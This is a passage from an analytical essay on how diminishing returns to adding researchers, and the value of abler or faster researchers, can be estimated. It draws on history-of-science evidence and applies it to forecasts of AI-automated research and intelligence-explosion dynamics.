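The obvious way to measure λ, looking at how progress changed when research effort grew, is difficult because effort and technology have grown together, fairly smoothly, for as long as good figures exist.

If technology grows at a steady percentage rate, the boost from rising research effort must exactly offset the drag from ideas getting harder to find. In the equation, this means

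λ × growth rate of research effort = β × growth rate of technology

Economists usually measure technology as total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Erdil and colleagues report that US total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort, in the wage-adjusted units of Bloom and colleagues, grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives a ratio of λ to β of about 0.27, and every pair of values with that ratio fits the two averages equally well.

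| If λ is | β must be about |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no penalty) | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |

Year-to-year deviations from the trend could in principle separate λ from β, but there aren't enough of them. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, which by a rule of thumb in the survey multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05. For telling λ from β, the 67 annual observations therefore carry about as much information as three independent ones.

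Erdil and colleagues fitted a statistical version of the equation anyway and got a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Two standard errors either way runs from below zero to about 3. That range includes every value anyone has seriously proposed, as well as zero, at which researchers would make no difference at all. When they reran the fit on 100 simulated histories, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Their estimate of the ratio was much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06 among the runs with a positive λ. This helps forecasters, because the ratio is most of what they need to judge whether progress accelerates.

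Jones had run into the same problem in the 2002 paper. A regression that left λ free gave 4.5, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery more than twentyfold. Jones called this implausible and blamed the business cycle, because a boom raises measured productivity and research hiring at the same time. Jones then fixed λ at values from 0.25 to 1, a range that "seems reasonable", and estimated the rest of the model. In one version, the model explained 97.5% of the variation in productivity with λ at 1 and 97.2% with λ at 0.25. Because the fit barely changed with λ, the range reflects Jones's judgement rather than a measurement.

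A sharp break in the trend would be more informative. If research effort suddenly doubled, the effect of λ would appear at once, before technology had advanced enough for β to matter much. It would also help if research suddenly stopped growing as a share of the workforce. Jones calculated how long productivity growth would then take to fall by half if the workforce grew by 1% a year. With the ratio of λ to β held at 0.20 in each case, it would take 13 years if λ is 1, 26 years if it is 0.5 and 51 years if it is 0.25. But the postwar record contains no clean break of this kind.

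Other researchers use variation across countries or industries, and often count patents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects such estimates, with exponents on research input ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. Kortum's estimates from US patents, made in the early 1990s, lie between 0.12 and 0.3. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which Erdil and colleagues cite, also finds fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

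These estimates make it somewhat harder to believe in a λ close to 1, but we can't use them to tell 0.4 from 0.7. Most of them imply a heavier penalty than AI forecasters assume, but there are good reasons to doubt them. Patent counts treat trivial and important patents equally, and changes in patent law can move the count when discovery hasn't changed. Errors in measuring research input also tend to pull the estimated exponent toward zero. And doubling one country's researchers while its neighbours don't double theirs is different from doubling the whole world's, because much of the duplication happens across borders.

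None of these estimates includes a separate exponent for quality. Estimating one would require a third data series, on researchers' average ability, that moved independently of both the number of researchers and the level of technology. Average ability has probably changed a great deal, but it seems to have moved in step with the number of researchers, which would make their effects hard to separate.

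### Falling ability can look like duplication

The number of researchers in the United States grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the workforce rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% over the same period. They define ability as the amount of effective research labour a person supplies, and infer it from earnings.

They get this from a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research, partly based on what they are good at. Two patterns in the earnings data suggest that expansion drew in weaker candidates. Researchers' earnings varied more after 1960, as one would expect if the profession was taking in a broader range of people. Researchers who left for other work also earned less than those who stayed. People who switch probably found the choice close, so the marginal researcher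 seems to have been less able than the average one.

Most of the estimated decline comes from the growth of college education. Researchers became a smaller share of graduates, which by itself slightly raised their average ability, but the number of graduates grew so much that this made little difference.

If the number of researchers grows sixfold and their average ability falls by 49%, research labour grows to about 3.1 times its original level. If research lost nothing to duplication, waiting or coordination, the true λ would be 1. But an economist who counted heads would see six times the researchers produce 3.1 times the progress, after allowing for β, and would infer a λ of about 0.62. This is very close to the 0.6 that some AI forecasters use. The match is a coincidence, since nobody derived 0.6 this way, but weaker recruits alone could produce a penalty of the usual size.

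If researchers also duplicate each other's work, that effect combines with the fall in average ability. With ability counted inside the exponent, a true λ of 0.8 would look like 0.5 in the headcount data, and 0.8 would be the better figure for identical AI copies. This correction applies only when researchers' share of the workforce grows, as it did after 1960. If the whole population doubles and the same share of it does research, average ability needn't fall, but twice as many researchers can still duplicate each other's work. Ekerdt and Wu also distinguish their effect, which depends on researchers' share of the workforce, from λ, which depends on the number of researchers.

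In the historical data, falling researcher ability can be mistaken for an effect of β as easily as for an effect of λ. Ekerdt and Wu focus on β. They find that earlier studies mistook part of the decline in ability for ideas getting harder to find, and that correcting this makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. A newer abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, reports similar results, with average ability falling by half.

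The 49% is uncertain because it depends on a model of why people earn what they do, and earnings can become more unequal for reasons unrelated to who enters a profession. For example, employers may have started paying more for the same differences in talent. Pay is also an imperfect measure of how much researchers discover, especially in universities.

In an appendix to a later version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence that doesn't rely on pay. They compare test scores from two large surveys of young Americans, one begun in 1979 and the other in 1997. Among those who became scientists and engineers, scores were lower and more spread out in the later group, while everyone else's scores showed no such change. Duplication can't explain this, because people took the tests before they became researchers.

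Patent data show a similar pattern. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. The comparison is between patents granted in the same year, so both groups faced the same stock of undiscovered ideas and the same crowding, and neither β nor λ should produce a gap. Differences in experience could produce one, however. Ekerdt and Wu count only patents from an inventor's first ten years, but acknowledge that they still can't fully separate lower ability from shorter careers.

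The same appendix contains an equation for ideas that applies the exponent λ to the total ability of all researchers. The penalty therefore applies to quality as well as numbers, as in the 2002 paper by Jones, and again without an argument that more able researchers duplicate each other's work. Ekerdt and Wu don't need one, because they want to know how much research labour there was, and for that it is enough to treat one person with twice the ability as interchangeable with two people. The assumption matters only when others use the equation to predict what happens as researchers become much more able.

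### The values forecasters use

AI forecasters have little evidence about λ, so they choose it largely by judgement. Tom Davidson's earlier model of how quickly AI might take off used 0.7. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and say in a footnote that they are "not aware of good evidence" about its value. Other forecasts use 0.5 or 0.4.

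The differences look small but compound quickly.

| λ | Pace with twice the researchers | With ten times | With a thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5.0 times | 126 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 4.0 times | 63 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |

For a doubling, the choice hardly matters. For a thousandfold increase, which is quite possible with AI copies, the highest value gives eight times as much progress as the lowest. In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden vary the product of λ and the importance of labour relative to computing power from 0.15 to 0.6. If the importance of labour stays at their central figure of 0.5, λ ranges from 0.3 to 1.2.

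Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to the bottom row. If λ is 0.4 at every workforce size, a thousand average researchers make only as much progress as one average researcher working 16 times faster. Greenblatt finds 0.4 implausible over the whole range from one researcher to a thousand, but thinks it is reasonable for a modest increase in a workforce that is already large.

That seems right, and the two judgements are compatible if λ falls as the group grows, as it did in the example based on Amdahl's law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.9 from one researcher to ten, 0.7 from ten to a hundred and 0.4 from a hundred to a thousand. The thousand then make 100 times the progress of one. A company that already has several hundred researchers would correctly measure its own λ as 0.4, but applying that value to the whole range would give only 16 times.

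With the varying values of λ, it takes about 14 average researchers to match one person with ten times the solo output, whereas a constant λ of 0.4 implies 316. The number is much smaller because most of the comparison happens among the first ten researchers, where the penalty is light. A large laboratory that finds its extra hires add little has evidence about its next hundred people, but it can't use the same exponent to work out how many average researchers would replace one brilliant researcher working alone.

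## What the history of science shows about able researchers duplicating each other

Growth statistics combine duplication with every other cause of the penalty. Records of individual discoveries can at least partly isolate duplication, because they show which researchers found the same thing. They can also help show whether rivals duplicate the most able scientists' work more, less or equally often compared with other people's. The studies below measure ability by papers, citations or reputation, which are rough proxies for solo output.

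### Merton's argument about genius

The sociologist Robert Merton collected cases in which scientists working independently had made the same discovery, and called them "multiples". According to the economist Carolyn Stein, his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* assembled 264 of them. Merton argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his examples, retold in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

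Merton argued that others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes one genius as equivalent to "a considerable array of other scientists of varying degrees of talent". His evidence was partly that undeniable geniuses had been involved in so many multiple discoveries. He was disagreeing with people who thought the individual genius superfluous because, in the words of the subtitle of one of his magazine articles, great scientists' discoveries are "so often duplicated, independently, by lesser men" (quoted in Garfield, 2004).

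Merton's "array" is a finite group of researchers who together could replace one exceptional researcher, which counts against the view that no number of ordinary researchers could. But the array might include other exceptional people, so we can't conclude that average researchers would be enough.

Even if rivals keep duplicating geniuses, it doesn't follow that able researchers suffer the full penalty and that quality belongs inside the exponent. In the earlier example of 50 researchers choosing at random among 100 ideas, each project runs the same risk of duplication no matter who does it. Someone who finishes ten projects a year will be involved in about ten times as many multiples as someone who finishes one, even though others duplicate the same share of each person's work.

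The two versions of the equation give different results when everybody improves. In the example, if all 50 researchers finish two projects instead of one (roughly the inside version), the share of projects that are repeats rises from 21% to 36%. If each project becomes twice as valuable instead (the outside version), the share stays at 21%. A famous scientist's long list of multiples is compatible with both versions.

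We would learn more by comparing the share of able scientists' work that rivals duplicated with the share for other scientists. A larger share for able scientists would suggest that they crowd onto the same ideas, which could push the exponent on quality below λ. A smaller share would suggest that they work on problems others can't solve, which would favour the outside version.

Merton's cases can't show these shares, because a list of multiples leaves out the discoveries that nobody duplicated. The list is also biased. Merton notes that much of the evidence is in scientists' letters, diaries, notebooks and biographies, and famous scientists have more biographers. When two obscure chemists make the same minor discovery, probably nobody records the duplication.

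Merton also had a good argument that duplication isn't always wasteful. We know who succeeded at a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. When twenty researchers each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, as in the earlier example, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds and a 61% chance that two or more do. A funder who responded to the duplicates by supporting only one researcher next time would cut the chance of a solution from 88% to 10%. The twenty are still only about nine times as likely to succeed as one person, but nobody could have avoided that penalty by reassigning the "redundant" researchers in advance. A second discovery can also confirm the first or draw attention to a result people had overlooked.

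### How often rivals make the same discovery

Estimating the rate of duplication requires data on a whole population of projects, not a list of famous coincidences. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, this implies a risk of about 2.5% per project.

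Other methods also mostly give low rates of duplication. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of the new technical terms that caught on appeared in more than one paper in their first year, and that overstates independent discovery because the same author can write two papers. About 0.02% of US patents led to a formal dispute over who invented something first.

In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to say that somebody had beaten them to a result, even after Hagstrom adjusted for how many papers they had published. This is weak evidence that able scientists get duplicated more, and not just because they publish more.

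Citations depend on the topic as well as the person, so an average scientist in a fashionable field would tend to have both more citations and more rivals.

Merton's claim about genius requires eventual rediscovery, which is also different from simultaneous discovery. Clancy calculates that if an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance each year of somebody else publishing it, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which he suggests might be more realistic for important ideas, that chance is only 12%. So Merton's claim may hold for the great discoveries but not for most others.

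### Races in structural biology

The best data on duplication come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Before publishing a structure, they must deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps it hidden until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive's dates to find cases where two or more teams deposited structures of the same or a very similar molecule before any of them could see a rival's result.

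They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. This share lets us estimate how much of the parallelization penalty comes from exact duplication. When researchers choose at random among equally good ideas, doubling their number multiplies distinct discoveries by 2 minus the share of projects that have a rival. With a share of 5%, the multiplier is 1.95, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.96. Duplication alone would produce a λ of 0.6 only if nearly half of all projects had a rival.

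If that is roughly right, then at the field's current size duplication hardly affects the choice between the two versions of the equation. Even if able researchers only finish more projects, and so the duplication part of the penalty applies to them in full, doubling their solo output still gives 1.95 times the progress. Most of a penalty as large as 0.6 would have to come from other causes, such as waiting, coordination or weaker recruits.

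This calls for caution, because the 5% covers only races that both teams finished. It leaves out teams that gave up or changed direction earlier, and projects that overlap only in part. The penalty would also grow with the field. In the same simple model, ten times as many researchers choosing from the same ideas would make about 8 times as many distinct discoveries, but a hundred times as many researchers would make only 20 times as many, because they would have nearly run out of ideas.

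Losing a race to publish hurts a paper less than scientists expect. The losing paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winner and is nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, the respondents expected a citation penalty of 59%. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. Losing scientists' later work also receives 20% fewer citations, and novices' later work 34% fewer.

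In the theory of credit-seeking researchers, people leave crowded projects because they expect to have to share the credit. The actual penalty gives them only a modest reason to leave, but they imagine a larger penalty, which gives them a much stronger reason. Scientists' pessimism might therefore reduce duplication, though it presumably also makes them rush.

Not all of the losing team's work is wasted, either. Hill and Stein looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that had already deposited when they lost. They tended to add more structures, say more about what the protein does, and build on the winner's results.

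High-ranked teams beat low-ranked ones in some races and lost to them in others, so the winners were hard to predict. The better teams therefore weren't working only on problems that no one else could solve. But such overlap is especially likely in structural biology, because the questions have one right answer and researchers solve 91% of the proteins with the same technique, X-ray crystallography. Two economists who study the minimum wage, by contrast, can easily write quite different papers.

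The races also support the worry about Merton's sample. A high-reputation laboratory that beats a little-known one gets 65% of the two papers' citations, while a little-known laboratory that beats a high-reputation one gets only 46%. Readers pay more attention to the better-known laboratory's discovery and probably remember it longer.

### Promising projects attract crowds

Proteins also vary a lot around the 5% average, because scientists can often tell in advance which ones matter. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would get, using only information available before anyone started work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. More promising proteins attracted more teams. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

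In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model how scientists decide when to stop working on a project. Waiting improves the work but raises the risk that a rival publishes first. The most promising projects draw the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects most and do their worst work on them. The archive data fit this prediction. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their findings two months sooner than scientists working on lower-priority proteins, and did significantly worse work.

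Stein (2021) reports that the pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. This suggests that competition causes at least part of the pattern, though some of it may arise because important proteins are harder to work on.

Researchers do crowd onto the best ideas, and this lowers the quality of their work as well as duplicating it. But this isn't evidence that *more able* researchers crowd more. If anybody can look up which proteins are promising, average researchers will pursue them too, and making everyone better at judging projects won't change much. Greater ability would make crowding worse mainly in fields where only the best researchers can currently tell which ideas are good and can't see what the others are working on.

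Making researchers faster might cause as much rushing as adding more of them. Scientists rush because a rival might finish this month, and that risk rises whether the number of rivals doubles or the same rivals work twice as fast.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a natural experiment because it changed conditions for some researchers and not others, for reasons unrelated to their work. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran studied what happened when 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, where about 29,400 mathematicians had been active before 1990.

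The newcomers were few, but from 1992 to 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, four times the American average. They were also concentrated in certain fields, because decades of isolation had led the two countries to specialize differently. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. So the influx affected some Americans much more than others. Borjas and Doran measured each American's exposure by how closely the fields of that person's earlier papers matched those of Soviet papers.

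Americans whose fields matched the Soviet ones perfectly would have published about 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than Americans whose fields had no correlation with them. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American's output. Hardly anyone was at that extreme, though, and the highest correlation among the ten most prolific American mathematicians was 0.63. The quarter of Americans with the most similar research also wrote about 20% fewer highly cited papers.

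Borjas and Doran tested whether the newcomers added to the total or just replaced work Americans would have done. They compared the actual number of papers with two forecasts of the number without the newcomers. The table gives papers per year.

| | Forecast, 1992–1999 | Actual, 1992–1999 | Forecast, 1992–2008 | Actual, 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most Soviet-like research | 5,062 | 4,015 | 3,880 | 3,351 |
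| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | 7,548 | 7,399 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | – | 432 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 | 7,548 | 7,831 |

If the émigrés' papers had displaced no others, the total for the 1990s would have been 371 above the forecast. It was 236 below, a difference of more than three standard errors. This looks like almost complete crowding out. But over the longer period the total was 284 above the forecast, and the standard error was 167, so we can't distinguish this from the 432 we'd expect with no crowding out. The forecasts are also far from perfect, since in the 1990s the Americans with the least Soviet-like research published 39% more than predicted.

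### Competition for jobs is not duplication of ideas

Even if the crowding out was complete, it could have come from able mathematicians competing for a fixed number of jobs and journal pages rather than from duplicating each other's work.

The number of jobs was close to fixed. Mathematics departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number fell at the leading departments. Americans whose fields closely matched the Soviet ones became more likely to change institutions or stop publishing, especially early in their careers. Mathematicians who lost research jobs or ended up with heavier teaching loads would probably have written many of the missing papers.

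Borjas and Doran tried to separate the effects of competition for jobs and competition for journal space by comparing countries. Output in Soviet-like fields fell more in countries that received more émigrés relative to their size, which suggests that competition for jobs mattered. It also fell more in countries whose mathematicians published in internationally shared journals, which suggests that competition for pages and readers did too. However, the clearest results come from only ten countries.

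Neither of these is part of the parallelization penalty, which is calculated as if jobs and journals double along with the researchers. Counting papers also makes it hard to detect a benefit. If journals print the same number of papers but the new ones are better, mathematics advances faster without the count changing. When Borjas and Doran included the émigrés, citations to American-based work were about 4% above the longer-run forecast, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

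Some evidence suggests that American and Soviet mathematicians had not been duplicating each other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled, and they cited old Soviet papers more often. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

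The Soviet Union and the United States both had some of the best mathematicians in the world, but they spent decades working on different things. This is a problem for the idea that very able people all converge on the same questions. The two countries diverged partly because of exceptional individuals. Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold drew talented people into fields that Americans mostly neglected, while John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the topology of manifolds in the United States. The First World War also made research diverge, over a shorter period. Clancy describes a study of paper titles which found that research in the two warring blocs became less alike each year while communication between them was disrupted.

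But isolation, politics and funding also pushed Soviet and American mathematics apart, so researchers who share journals and conferences might converge more. Clancy also suggests that each side may have already found, or heard about, the other's most important results, which would explain why the total impact on mathematics was so hard to see.

### The experiment nobody has run

To find the exponent on quality, we'd want to make everyone in a field more able by a known amount, keep the number of researchers the same, and see how much faster the field progressed, but nobody has done this with people.

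The natural experiments change the ability of a few people, or move them. Borjas and Doran discuss a study by Azoulay, Zivin and Wang, who found that scientists became much less productive after a superstar collaborator died. This shows a star's value to close collaborators, but not to the whole field. Azoulay and colleagues said they could think of "no experiment, natural or otherwise" that would reveal the value to the field. Studies of the scientists who left Nazi Germany have a similar limitation. Doctoral students suffered when they lost an eminent supervisor, but colleagues who stayed didn't become measurably less productive.

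The influx of Soviet mathematicians was closer to a test of greater ability, as opposed to greater numbers, than it first appears. Since the number of jobs barely changed, more able mathematicians partly replaced average ones instead of adding to their number. But the influx affected only a small part of the profession, and the émigrés brought decades of unfamiliar results with them, so any gain could have come from those results and not from their ability.

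Better education or better instruments can improve a whole field at once, but here too, other things change at the same time. Education has usually improved while the number of researchers was growing, and that growth can bring in weaker recruits, as the estimates of falling researcher ability show. A new instrument often makes new problems solvable, so a burst of discoveries after it arrives might come from having more to discover, even if researchers duplicate each other as much as before.

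## What more copies, faster copies and better copies each add to AI research

An AI developer can come close to doubling the ability of all its AI researchers while keeping their number fixed, which nobody can do with human researchers. Better software lets a developer run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or get more useful work out of each copy. These gains are subject to different amounts of the parallelization penalty. In this section, "quality" means solo output unless otherwise stated. A copy's solo output depends on its speed and on how much each step of its work achieves.

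### A fixed stock of computing power

Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a formula for what each gain adds when a developer's computing power stays the same:

research labour ∝ (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed)^0.3 × (output per token)

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Cost reduction is the factor by which the computing needed per token falls. Speed is the factor by which the number of tokens one copy produces per second rises, with the computing per token unchanged. Output per token is the amount of research done per token. Research labour is measured in units of working speed, so a value of 2 means the laboratory gets as much done as if its original staff all worked twice as fast.

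The exponents follow from counting copies. A copy that produces s tokens a second, at a cost of k units of computing each, uses k × s units a second. A developer with C units a second can therefore run N = C/(k × s) copies. If the exponent λ applies to the number of copies, while speed and output per token (p) count in full, then

research labour = N^λ × s × p = C^λ × (1/k)^λ × s^(1−λ) × p

Greenblatt sets λ to 0.7. Halving the cost per token doubles the number of copies, which multiplies labour by 2^0.7, or 1.62. Doubling the speed makes each copy twice as productive but halves the number of copies, so labour is multiplied by 2 × 0.5^0.7, or 1.23. Doubling the output per token doubles labour, because it changes neither the number of copies nor their speed.

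| Gain | λ = 1 (no penalty) | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cost per token | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Twice the speed | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| Twice the output per token | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without a penalty, speed would add nothing, because one fast copy would do as much as the two slow ones it replaced. As the penalty grows, speed becomes more valuable and cheapness becomes less valuable. The two are worth the same at λ = 0.5.

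Better models often take more computing to run, and the formula also shows when they are worth it. If a larger model takes twice the computing per token, the developer can run only half as many copies, so each token has to achieve at least 1.62 times as much to make up for the loss. Without the parallelization penalty, it would have to achieve twice as much. The penalty therefore strengthens the case for using computing on a better model instead of more copies.

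Greenblatt used the formula to estimate how much labour a developer gains from better algorithms. Cheaper models also tend to be faster, since a smaller model has fewer layers for each token to pass through in sequence. Greenblatt guesses that speed rises with the cube root of the cost reduction, so halving the cost multiplies labour by 1.74 instead of 1.62. He also guesses that doubling algorithmic efficiency would let a developer cut running costs by a factor of about 2.4. Together, these guesses imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency exactly doubles research labour, which Greenblatt calls a coincidence. This estimate left out output per token, and he raised it after Tom Davidson argued that he had undervalued gains in capability.

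Full credit for output per token is an assumption of the formula, not a result of the algebra. As with human researchers, that credit is too high if better tokens only let each copy finish more projects before it learns what the others have found.

### Thirty times more or thirty times faster

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of research labour, because experiments also need computing power, which stays fixed.

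At their λ of 0.6, 30 times as many researchers supply 30^0.6, or 7.7, times the labour, which multiplies the pace by 2.8. Researchers who think 30 times as fast supply the full 30 times the labour, which multiplies the pace by 5.5. Both changes together multiply it by about 15. To get the same 5.5-fold gain from numbers alone, the company would need about 290 times as many researchers.

Speed wins easily here because it is assumed not to reduce the number of copies. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer has to give up copies to run the remaining ones faster. If thinking 30 times as fast left room for only a thirtieth as many copies, labour would rise 3.9-fold and the pace 2.0-fold, compared with a 2.8-fold rise in pace from extra copies. So whether faster researchers beat more numerous ones depends on whether the speed uses computing power that could have run more copies.

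The figure of 15 is one of several estimates Davidson and Houlden consider for the initial boost. They settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because less capable AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

### The slow corporations

We can also judge what faster and better researchers would add by imagining the loss of the ones we have. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe three companies with the same total computing power.

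| | Staff | Ability | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | Nobody above the median of a leading AI company | One week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | The usual mixture | One year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | Everyone world-class | 50 years of work in one year |

They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If so, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, since its advantages over NormalCorp are at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be severely slowed but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why further gains become small at just the level today's laboratories have reached.

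Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a penalty that increases with the size of the workforce. They chose the staff numbers to match a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Each step in staff multiplies labour by only about 3, while each step in working time multiplies it by 50. Even at λ = 0.4, having 50 times the workers is worth only a 4.8-fold gain in speed, and matching a 50-fold gain would take nearly 18,000 times the workers. However, the 50-fold gain includes a factor of three for working around the clock and an allowance for AI systems coordinating better than people do, so only part of it comes from faster thinking.

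The guesses fit Davidson and Houlden's square-root rule reasonably well. AutomatedCorp's staff numbers and working time multiply labour by about 160, which under that rule would multiply the pace by 13. To multiply the pace by 20, the higher quality of the staff would have to multiply labour by another 2.5.

The comparison is weakest on researcher quality. SlowCorp loses its best people and keeps its median, whereas AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of NormalCorp's best and has nobody better. If a few outstanding researchers choose the direction for everyone else, losing them could do great harm, while adding thousands more like them might help much less. A fairer test would make every researcher in one company worse and every researcher in the other better by the same amount. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this, but they thought readers would find it harder to imagine researchers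 far above the human range.

SlowCorp might also do badly for reasons that have no counterpart in AutomatedCorp. People get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week, because they need time to get started. Today's research methods also suit today's ratio of researchers to computing power, so a sudden change in either direction would be disruptive at first. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the field has coped with a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power over 12 years. This is good evidence that researchers can adapt eventually, but weaker evidence of how much a company would gain in its first year. The thought experiment is useful for checking whether someone's guesses are consistent, but it can't isolate what ability contributes because it changes speed, numbers and ability together.

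### When progress accelerates

These are all one-off gains. Once AI systems do the research, better software supplies more and better researchers, who improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

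Forecasters infer r from the past. When the number of researchers and the level of software both grow at steady percentage rates, the balance from growth economics applies, and λ times the growth of researchers equals β times the growth of software. Therefore

r = growth of software / growth of researchers = λ/β

Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows about 2.5-fold a year while laboratory staff grow about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.33 times a year and staff 1.24 times, so r, the ratio of the two, is 1.07. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

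This definition works only if cumulative input doubles because the workforce grows. If a constant workforce keeps working until its cumulative input has doubled, software doubles about 1/β times instead of λ/β times, because people who work longer don't get in each other's way as extra people do. With λ and β both at 0.6, that is 1.67 doublings, although r is 1.

Now suppose that each doubling of software brings u doublings in the number of copies and v doublings in each copy's solo output. The growth rate of software then changes with the level of software, A, as follows:

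quality inside the exponent: growth rate ∝ A^(λ(u+v)−β)

quality outside the exponent: growth rate ∝ A^(λu+v−β)

Progress accelerates when the exponent on A is positive. Dividing by λ and writing 1/r for β/λ gives the conditions

quality inside: u + v > 1/r

quality outside: u + v/λ > 1/r

The table shows how large r has to be when u and v add up to 1.

| What a doubling of software brings | Quality inside | Quality outside, λ = 0.6 | Quality outside, λ = 0.4 |
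|---|---|---|---|
| Only more copies (u = 1, v = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each (u = v = 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Only more solo output (u = 0, v = 1) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

So a forecaster who puts r at 0.8 would expect progress to fade if quality is inside the exponent. With the same r, progress would accelerate if quality is outside the exponent and half of each doubling goes into solo output.

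This matters even if copies don't become smarter. Under Greenblatt's cube-root guess, halving a model's cost by shrinking it also makes it 1.26 times as fast. The developer gets two thirds of a doubling in copies and one third of a doubling in solo output. At λ = 0.6, r then only has to be above 0.82.

Dividing v by λ converts solo output into headcount equivalents. A forecaster who has already expressed AI quality in headcount equivalents should use the first condition, because dividing by λ again would count the advantage twice.

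If quality has its own exponent θ, the condition becomes u + vθ/λ > 1/r. Suppose abler copies work on the same ideas so often that θ is only 0.3, while λ is 0.6. If u and v are both 0.5, r would have to be above 1.33 instead of the usual 1.

Even when r is high enough for progress to accelerate, λ affects how quickly it accelerates. Chan and colleagues average the estimates from Ho and Whitfill to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from a doubling of software every 4.5 months, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is the opposite of a penalty. If r stays at about 1.39 and λ is 0.6, their method gives about 37 months with quality inside the exponent, and about 18 months with quality outside it and half of each doubling going into solo output. On these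 numbers, where quality is placed matters about as much as whether there is a moderate penalty or none.

### Why a harsher penalty can favour better researchers

In the table of minimum values for r, a harsher penalty on researcher numbers makes acceleration easier when quality is outside the exponent. This surprising result follows from how forecasters infer β.

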